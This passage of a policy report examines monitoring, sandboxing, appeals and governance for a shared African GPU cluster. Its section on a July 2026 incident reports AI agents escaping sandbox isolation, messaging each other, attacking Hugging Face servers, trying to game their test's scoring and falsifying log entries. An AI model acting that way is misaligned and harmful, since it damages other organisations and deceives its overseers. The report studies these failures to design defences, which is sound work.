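Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip signs a statement about the program inside, using a key the manufacturer built in. A Kenyan hospital might one day use this to show the staff of a cluster in Cape Town that it was running an approved program, without letting them read its patients' records. Nvidia's H100 already has the basic parts, but Ansari says the technology is not yet ready for jobs that span several GPUs.

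Sealing a job reduces both safety and independence. Staff could not look inside a sealed job if they became suspicious, so a cluster should offer sealing only to projects with a good reason for it. The proof would also be only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's key, and an African facility would be relying on an American company to vouch for what had run on the facility's own machine.

To provide a proof of training, a team would save copies of its model at intervals and record which data it trained on between copies. A checker would then repeat a few of those stretches of training and compare the results. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 100 copies take up about 1.6 terabytes, and repeating 1% of a run of 33,000 GPU-hours takes 330 GPU-hours. Both are manageable. But the checker needs the training data for each repeated stretch, so if the data is medical records, this kind of proof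 would remove much of the privacy it was supposed to protect.

Metering on the chip would add little for a university, whose scheduler already records the hours used. It would be more useful to an outside inspector who cannot trust the operator's records. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores a substitute that inspectors could use, which infers how heavily a GPU is in use from delays in its calculations and memory.

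Ansari's main conclusion is that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least mature. The organization running a shared cluster is in a much better position because it owns the machines and writes the conditions of use. Most of the mechanisms it needs already exist.

### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

The threats discussed so far are dishonest users and thieves. But in July 2026, an approved workload run by its owner's staff attacked another organisation.

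OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to cheat.

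The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company detected the intrusion itself but did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the agents to the attack only on 20 July, nine days after it began.

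METR's findings have limits. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They had about 1,300 long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. But OpenAI's own account matches theirs on the main events, and the company had little reason to exaggerate something so embarrassing.

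The useful signal of the attack was in the network records. If a job is not supposed to reach the internet, any outside connection should trigger an alarm, whatever it contains. User vetting would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI knew exactly who had started the jobs and why. A comparison of approved and actual hours might have shown nothing odd, and a classifier would have correctly labelled the jobs as inference.

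OpenAI had enough monitoring to notice the problem weeks before the attack, but nobody who saw the warnings halted the work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but that the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand the messages' significance. Axios reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

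OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxes, restricted their internet access, and put more computing into monitoring what the models write as they reason. A university could copy the first two measures cheaply by giving agent jobs no outside access except to a short list of addresses. Researchers still need to install software, and the OpenAI agents had passed messages through a shared store of software packages. A cluster should therefore provide a copy of the packages that jobs can read but not change. It should also keep its logs outside the jobs' reach, because METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

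An African cluster is unlikely to run models as capable as OpenAI's best, at least at first. But OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon. A student who leaves an agent running over a weekend may be as surprised by the result as OpenAI was.

### What 300 users justify

Staff time, not equipment, limits how much a small cluster can monitor. If 1,000 GPUs each produced seven readings nine times a second, as in the MIT data, the records would take up only about 22 gigabytes a day. Checking the alerts is much more expensive. Suppose 300 users with 100 projects submit 1,500 jobs a day, a classifier gets 3% of them wrong, every mistake raises an alert, and each check takes ten minutes:

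| Monitoring | Checks a week | Staff time a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved and actual hours, if 5% of projects raise a flag | 5 | 50 minutes |
| Classifying only jobs above 100 GPU-hours, if these are 1% of the total | About 3 | Half an hour |
| Classifying every job | 315 | 52 hours |
| Reading every job's code | 10,500 | 1,750 hours |

Classifying every job would occupy more than one of the African Compute Initiative's four new engineers, and nearly all the alerts would be false. Heim and colleagues worried that even a 5% error rate might be too high for a commercial provider that had to report suspicious customers to a regulator. A university can tolerate more mistakes if an alert only leads to a polite question to the user, but 315 questions a week would soon annoy users and exhaust staff.

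The first two rows together take less than an hour and a half, and they would probably be worth doing even if nobody ever misused the cluster. A stuck job that holds eight GPUs from Friday evening to Monday morning wastes about 500 GPU-hours. Tang and colleagues wanted to classify jobs for much the same reason, to help operators run their machines more efficiently. Misuse should be rare among 300 approved users, so monitoring is easier to justify if it also finds idle chips and broken programs.

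Monitoring also reduces trust. A researcher who thinks staff at the host university are reading her code may keep her best work off the cluster, and a hospital may refuse to send any data. The conditions of use should list what the cluster records and how long it keeps each kind of record. The cluster could delete detailed readings after 90 days, but it needs to keep job records for at least as long as the project lasts, because investigators may have to trace a stolen account's activity back over several months.

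Records can also raise questions of data sovereignty. If a cluster sends its logs to a foreign monitoring service, the company running that service learns which African laboratories are working on what. Hugging Face had a related problem during its investigation, when it tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers with commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model on its own servers, which completed the analysis in hours instead of days and kept the stolen credentials in-house. A GPU cluster already has the hardware to do the same, and its engineers should install and test such a model before they need it.

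In a regional pool, each country could keep its detailed logs at home and share only usage totals for each user and project. The partners would still notice someone collecting computing hours at several sites, and Kenya would not have to send Nigeria a record of every program that Kenyan hospitals ran.

Nights and weekends are harder to cover. The agents' intrusion into Hugging Face spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day. Four engineers taking turns would each be on call one week in four, on top of their ordinary work. The cluster could reduce this burden by automatically pausing any job that breaks a clear rule, such as a ban on outside connections. The engineer could decide in the morning whether to let the job continue. An honest team with eight GPUs would lose at most a twelve-hour night, or 96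 GPU-hours, and much less if its program had saved its progress.

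## Who should run the safety controls

An engineer who decides whether a paused job may continue has power over the researcher waiting for it. The researcher can complain to somebody nearby if the engineer works for the university that houses the cluster. But if the engineer's employer is a chip company in California or a donor in London, the owners may again depend on outsiders for access to computing, which they built the cluster to avoid.

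That worry rests on three premises: people can use shared computing to do serious harm, checks on users and jobs reduce that harm, and whoever runs the checks gains power over the users. If all three are true, a cluster without checks is unsafe, and a cluster that lets outsiders run its checks becomes dependent again.

Misuse is a real risk, as the attack by OpenAI's agents showed, and it grows with the size of the compute allocation. Most people flagged by safety checks are innocent, and staff can ignore a true alarm. But the checks catch stolen accounts, stuck jobs and careless cryptocurrency miners with little effort, so giving them up would be a poor way to stay independent.

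The premise about power is the one that good design can weaken most. Running the checks involves writing rules, reading logs, suspending users and hearing appeals, and different people can do these tasks. An engineer who can pause a job for three days, but cannot change the rules or judge the appeal, can delay a rival's paper but not end the rival's project. Outside help also doesn't always bring dependence back. For example, a foreign security company that only sends warnings, which local staff may ignore, cannot stop anyone's work.

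### A flagged biology job

Suppose universities in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa jointly own 1,000 GPUs, housed at the South African university. A biochemist in Malawi, whose university and government pay nothing towards the cluster, wins 2,000 GPU-hours of open time to fine-tune a protein model to help design snakebite antivenoms. One Friday night, monitoring software detects her job reading a file of bacterial toxins that her application did not mention, and pauses the job.

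She may have downloaded a public collection of toxins without removing the ones that don't come from snakes. Or she, or someone using her account, may want the bacterial toxins. A biologist could probably tell which is true by reading her code and talking to her for half an hour. Her GPU-hours expire in four weeks, so she would lose the project if she were cleared too late.

### The supplier or a funder

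A large chip or cloud company can monitor a cluster day and night, and it may employ specialists in biological risk, whom the five universities lack. The cost is included in the price of the machine or the grant rather than charged separately. This offer is attractive to a new cluster with four engineers.

The company would also write the rules, and could change them whenever its lawyers or its government became more cautious. Its staff abroad would read the logs. The company's customer is the consortium, so the biochemist has no contract with the company and perhaps nobody to write to. The company loses almost nothing if it wrongly refuses one researcher in Malawi, but it could face a scandal if it wrongly lets her continue, so it will probably keep her job paused.

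A funder would at least care whether African researchers can use the cluster, but its money runs out. At a conference reported in Research ICT Africa's *What does Just AI look like in practice?* (2026), Sally Ncube warned that African AI strategies often include a clause making them subject to available funding. The African Observatory on Responsible AI, in a submission to the United Nations, describes a cycle in which AI governance initiatives on the continent start from nothing, grow, run out of funds and collapse. If a donor's staff ran the checks for three years and then left, the universities would have 300 users and nobody with experience of handling flags.

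### The host university

The host's engineers are closest to the machine and can stop an attack fastest. The university probably has a biosafety committee and a toxicologist on campus, so it could settle the biochemist's case by Monday afternoon. It pays the staff from its own budget, so the checks would continue if a donor left, for as long as the university kept funding them.

But the host's staff would see what researchers at four other universities were working on, and some of those researchers compete with the host's own. The host would also have little reason to take a risk for an outsider. According to its access form, the ilifu research cloud in Cape Town is available to its partners' faculty and research students. A Malawian biochemist would presumably have to find a partner to work with before anyone considered her project.

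A host can also come under pressure through its government. RightsCon, a large conference on digital rights, was planned for Zambia in May 2026, but Tech Policy Press' *Rethinking Norm Setting in Africa's Digital Present* reports that it was cancelled after reported Chinese pressure on the Zambian government. If one university alone decided who could use the cluster, pressure on its government could affect users in every country.

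South African law gives users of a host-run cluster a valuable protection. Anyone whose rights are harmed by unfair administrative action can ask for written reasons and go to court, and a public university's decision to suspend a user may well count as administrative action. The biochemist could use this right without being South African, though her GPU-hours would run out before the lawsuit ended. A treaty body like the SKA Observatory generally has immunity from lawsuits over its official work, so turning the cluster into one could remove this protection unless the treaty created another.

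### Each university for its own users

Members could instead check their own people. ACCESS, an American programme that allocates time on supercomputers at universities and research centres, makes each project's leader responsible for vetting the people who use the project's hours. Users must ask their home institution and the machine's operators which export or health-privacy laws apply to them. This spreads the work widely and keeps most personal information with people who already have it.

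An institution can add its own rules to the shared ones. EGI's *Infrastructure Manager Acceptable Use Policy and Conditions of Use (AUP)* requires users to work within the aims of the body that granted them access and to follow the shared conditions. A medical school could therefore bar its students from using patient records on the cluster, and the other four universities would not have to adopt the same rule.

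However, members would apply the rules unevenly. A university may hesitate to suspend a professor who brings in large grants, and a thief needs to find only one member that checks its accounts carelessly. The host's engineers would still need to be able to pause any job, because a security officer in Kigali cannot be expected to respond to every overnight alarm in Cape Town.

The biochemist fares worst here, because she has no member university. A collaborator in Ghana could sponsor her, but the sponsor would be responsible for a stranger's conduct and get little in return. If nobody volunteered, she couldn't use the open time she had won.

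### A body of the consortium's own

The fourth arrangement gives the checks to a small team that answers to a council of all five universities, and the SKA offers several models for this. SKAO describes its council's chair and vice-chair as independent people who represent no country, although the vice-chair appears to be the same person as Spain's voting representative in June 2026. A cluster's founding agreement could prevent this by requiring whoever takes the chair to give up any seat representing a member. SKAO also has a written schedule of which decisions its council may delegate and to whom. A similar schedule for the cluster would specify how long a duty engineer may keep a pause in place without anyone else's approval.

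Chrysostomou and colleagues add a useful limit on changing the rules. Except in an emergency, a revision takes effect only at the start of the next observing cycle. The same limit would stop a cluster's operators from writing a new rule to justify something they had already done to a user.

The SKA Director-General's decisions on breaches are final, so users cannot appeal them. The Director-General also released the rules and settles any ambiguity in them. A council that disliked a decision could presumably amend the rules or replace the Director-General, but neither would help the astronomer who had lost access. A cluster that copied this arrangement would have an independent chair, but its users would have no independent judge to hear their appeals.

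EuroHPC, the European supercomputing body, has a real appeal route, and the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Ninth Chamber)* (2026) is a good test of it. The case concerned a grant rather than computing time. In April 2022, 11 institutions applied together for money to develop biomedical software for very large computers. EuroHPC's evaluators gave the proposal 8 points out of 15, below the minimum of 10, and EuroHPC rejected it in August. The institutions asked for a review in September, EuroHPC refused them in April 2023, and three of them sued.

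EuroHPC argued that three members of a consortium could not sue without their coordinator, to whom it had addressed the decision. The court disagreed because the consortium had no legal existence of its own, so every member counted as having received the decision and could challenge it. The three still lost because they had not shown a manifest error in the scoring, and the court ordered them to pay EuroHPC's costs.

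The judgment came almost three and a half years after the rejection, by which time a new cluster would have lost most of its value. The internal review was faster, but EU law limits it to checking whether the evaluators followed the correct procedure. That would not help the biochemist, who would be complaining that staff had misunderstood her science. The institutions also had to ask twice before they saw even parts of the evaluation files.

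An African cluster should copy the court's independence and its view of who may appeal, but it needs a much faster panel that can review the substance of a case. The panel should hear the biochemist herself, even if the suspension letter went to her sponsor. It should also give her the evidence at the start, except for details that would help an attacker.

In one possible version, the software pauses her job on Friday night, and the duty engineer phones her on Saturday. A pause lapses after 72 hours unless a second person extends it. By Monday evening, a biologist on call and a member of the security team have read her code together and recorded which files they opened. They find that she doesn't need the bacterial toxins. She deletes them, the job resumes, and the cluster extends her deadline by three days.

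If the biologist still had doubts, the team could suspend her for up to two weeks, giving its reasons in writing. A panel of three would hear her appeal within those two weeks. Her country has none of the council's five votes, so users of open time should choose one of the panel's members. Another should be a biologist from a university with no stake in the case, and the chair should come from outside the consortium. Even if she needed the full 17 days to clear her name, she would have 11 days left before her hours expired.

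EuroHPC also has an outside auditor, the European Court of Auditors, which examines its accounts every year but not whether a computing centre suspended the right people. An auditor for the cluster would have to review suspensions too, perhaps by reading 20 cases a year, including some where staff saw a flag and did nothing. Otherwise the team could suspend too many users to look careful, or ignore most alarms to look fair.

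Li and Mueller (2026), in *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, recommend continuing audits for shared computing and workable ways for partners to leave. They also advise partners to agree in advance on whose law applies when laws conflict and who can physically enter the building. With five countries involved, the question of whose law applies will come up soon. For example, if the Nigerian police ask for a Nigerian user's logs and those logs are stored in Cape Town, the staff there need to know whether to hand them over.

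The four arrangements compare like this:

| | Supplier or funder | Host university | Consortium's own body | Each member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the rules | The company or donor | The host | A council of all members | The council sets a minimum; members add to it |
| Who reads the logs | Staff abroad | The host's staff | A few named security staff | Each member, for its own users |
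| Who can suspend a user | The company or donor | The host | The duty engineer for 72 hours, then the security team | The member, though the host must be able to pause jobs |
| Who hears appeals | Often nobody the user can reach | A university committee, then the courts | An independent panel | The user's own employer |
| Who pays | The buyer, in the price, or the donor | The host | All members, by share | Each member |
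| What survives a funder's exit | Little, if the funder ran or paid for the checks | Most of it, if the host budgets for it | Most of it, if members keep paying | Most of it, but unevenly |

The consortium's body looks best for users who don't belong to the host, and it is the only arrangement designed to keep suspensions separate from appeals. It is also the slowest to set up. The host's engineers will have to run the checks in the first year anyway, and members can vet their own users at any stage. The appeals panel is the urgent part, and it could start work when the first users arrive because it needs only three part-time people and a page of rules.

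### Savings groups as a model

Several African proposals start from local institutions instead of foreign observatories. The 18 papers described in Research ICT Africa's *New conference proceedings* argue for this in general terms, because imported rules often fit local laws and histories badly. Research ICT Africa's *Learning from the Just AI Conference* describes a study that applies the idea to community savings associations, drawing lessons for governing AI from how they handle trust, accountability, collective decisions and uncertainty. People already accept these associations as legitimate, while a new committee at a computing centre would have to earn that acceptance.

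Members of a savings group pool their money and lend it to one another. In South Africa alone, an estimated 11 million people belong to such groups, known there as stokvels. *Africa's women have invented finance's future* (Njuguna and Rivett, 2026) contrasts banks, which know their customers from documents and a credit score, with savings groups, whose members know one another as people. Staff at a compute cluster can likewise check an applicant's federated login, but a colleague who has worked with the applicant for years can tell them far more.

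An account on the website This Is Africa describes meetings of women's groups on the Kenyan coast in 2021. Each woman brought her savings for the week, and the secretary wrote the amount in a school exercise book. Because this happened at the meeting, a false entry would have been hard to hide. The cluster could review its suspensions in a similar way. Security officers from the five universities would join a half-hour call each month, and the team would read out every pause, every suspension and every time somebody opened a researcher's files. The calls would take 30 hours of the officers' time a year in total, and a host that kept pausing its rivals' jobs would have to explain why to them.

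The comparison has limits. A savings group can work because its members meet every week and know each other. Most of 300 users in several countries will never do so, though five security officers might. Familiarity also favours insiders, so someone nobody on the call knows, such as the biochemist in Malawi, would be at a disadvantage.

Jones and Amongin found in *'Money looks for money'* that joining a savings group in an eastern Ugandan village was often a first step towards borrowing from moneylenders, so these groups are not always an alternative to outside power. A locally run compute consortium could likewise leave its users dependent on outsiders if African staff ran the checks but relied on monitoring software that a foreign company could switch off.

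*The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026) proposes a federation whose delegates carry instructions from their members, who can recall them within days. The design is theoretical and has no track record like that of the savings groups. Recall would suit the universities' delegates on the cluster's council, but it would be a mistake for the appeals panel, because a judge who can lose the job over one unpopular decision will avoid unpopular decisions. The proposal also lets any group withdraw from a decision it did not accept, but this protects users only if they have an alternative. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a related distinction for trusts that manage people's data, whose members have much more say if they can instruct the trustee than if they can only leave.

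When a check has harmed someone, a panel also needs a way to remedy the harm. Jonas Kgomo proposed a "Redress Clause" at the Just AI Conference for harms that become visible only after a system is in use. On a cluster, redress could be as simple as giving the biochemist back the time she lost and sending her employer a letter stating that the flag was a mistake. The letter may matter more, since a rumour that she was working on bacterial toxins could persist for years.

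### Are the checks a pretext for exclusion?

Some researchers will suspect, with reason, that "safety" is a pretext for keeping out poorer institutions, political critics or competitors. Any check that depends on a supervisor's reference or a familiar university favours people who already have connections, and a government that pays for part of a cluster could call its opponents a security risk. Abolishing the checks would not solve this, because staff would still decide informally whom to trust and would leave no record.

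Publishing the figures would help. Suppose 30 of the 300 users are on open time and the cluster suspends ten people in a year. If the suspensions were random and unconnected, an average of one of the ten would come from that group, and four or more would come from it only about once in 80 years. A count of four would therefore give the council reason to investigate, though the cause might be inexperience rather than prejudice, since new users make more mistakes. The cluster should also publish how many appeals succeeded.

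Putting outsiders on committees will not be enough. Research ICT Africa reports that participants in global AI discussions often get a seat without any influence on the agenda or the outcome. The open-time member of the appeals panel therefore needs a full vote and the right to see the same files as the other two members.

### Can small facilities afford this?

If the consortium's body employs two people at 50,000 US dollars each and spends another $20,000 on the panel and the audit, it would cost $120,000, or $24,000 for each of the five universities. That would add less than 2 cents to each of the 7,008,000 usable GPU-hours of a thousand-GPU cluster. For a cluster of 100 GPUs, the same body would add about 17 cents an hour, or nearly 9% of a $2 market price, which is a lot for a university that struggles to pay for electricity.

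Small clusters should therefore share a safety panel. Ten facilities with 100 GPUs each could pay $12,000 apiece, but two people could not watch ten sites around the clock, and local engineers would still have to pause jobs. The African Observatory on Responsible AI favors strengthening existing institutions over creating new ones, and mentions the African Union's development agency and Smart Africa, an alliance of governments and companies. Either might manage the panel. National data protection authorities look like a poor choice because, as Research ICT Africa warns, governments already treat them as general AI regulators, although their mandate covers personal data and they have few resources.

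Africa already has some of the people needed to run the safety controls. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) has 25 authors, many of them at institutions in South Africa and Ghana, and the Global Center on AI Governance runs an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. People who study AI policy may not be able to read a network log, but some could judge appeals or help with an audit.

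A new consortium could also hire outsiders for a fixed period. When the first European machines opened, EuroHPC had PRACE, an older partnership that had reviewed supercomputer applications since 2010, review applications for it. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* reports that EuroHPC took over the work at the end of 2022. An African cluster could hire a foreign security company on similar terms, provided that local staff work alongside it from the first day, the consortium keeps the logs, and the contract has an end date. If a donor pays the company, the universities should set aside 120,000 dollars, enough to run their own body for a year, before the donor leaves.

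### Will suppliers demand stricter terms?

Weak checks could bring back the outside control that the owners wanted to avoid. If somebody used the cluster for a serious attack, its chip supplier might insist on monitoring the next cluster, and the US government could tighten its licence rules for the whole host country. On this view, the owners would give up less control by accepting a supplier's monitoring now.

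This is a good reason to have strong checks, but a weaker reason to let the supplier run them. A supplier that has to obey export law needs to know roughly how much computing the cluster provides to organisations based in restricted countries, but it does not need the biochemist's code. The consortium could send it those totals every three months, certified by the auditor, and promise to report a serious attack within a day. A supplier may ask for more, but it would have to explain why the audited totals weren't enough.

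Five universities can resist such demands better than one. *Twenty Finance Ministers Have Leverage. One Does Not* (Vota, 2026) argues that a single country has no leverage over a giant cloud company and that 20 negotiating together would have some. Five universities buying 1,000 GPUs are still a small customer, so they would do better to negotiate jointly with other African clusters, using one standard contract. The contract should forbid remote shutdown and prevent the supplier from adding monitoring conditions after delivery.

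The US government could make access to the logs a condition of future licences, since no contract binds it. The universities would then have to choose between newer chips and their users' privacy. The host, which wants the newest machine on its campus, should not be able to make that choice alone. The founding agreement could require all five universities to consent to any such condition, and the cluster could keep running on its existing chips while they decided.
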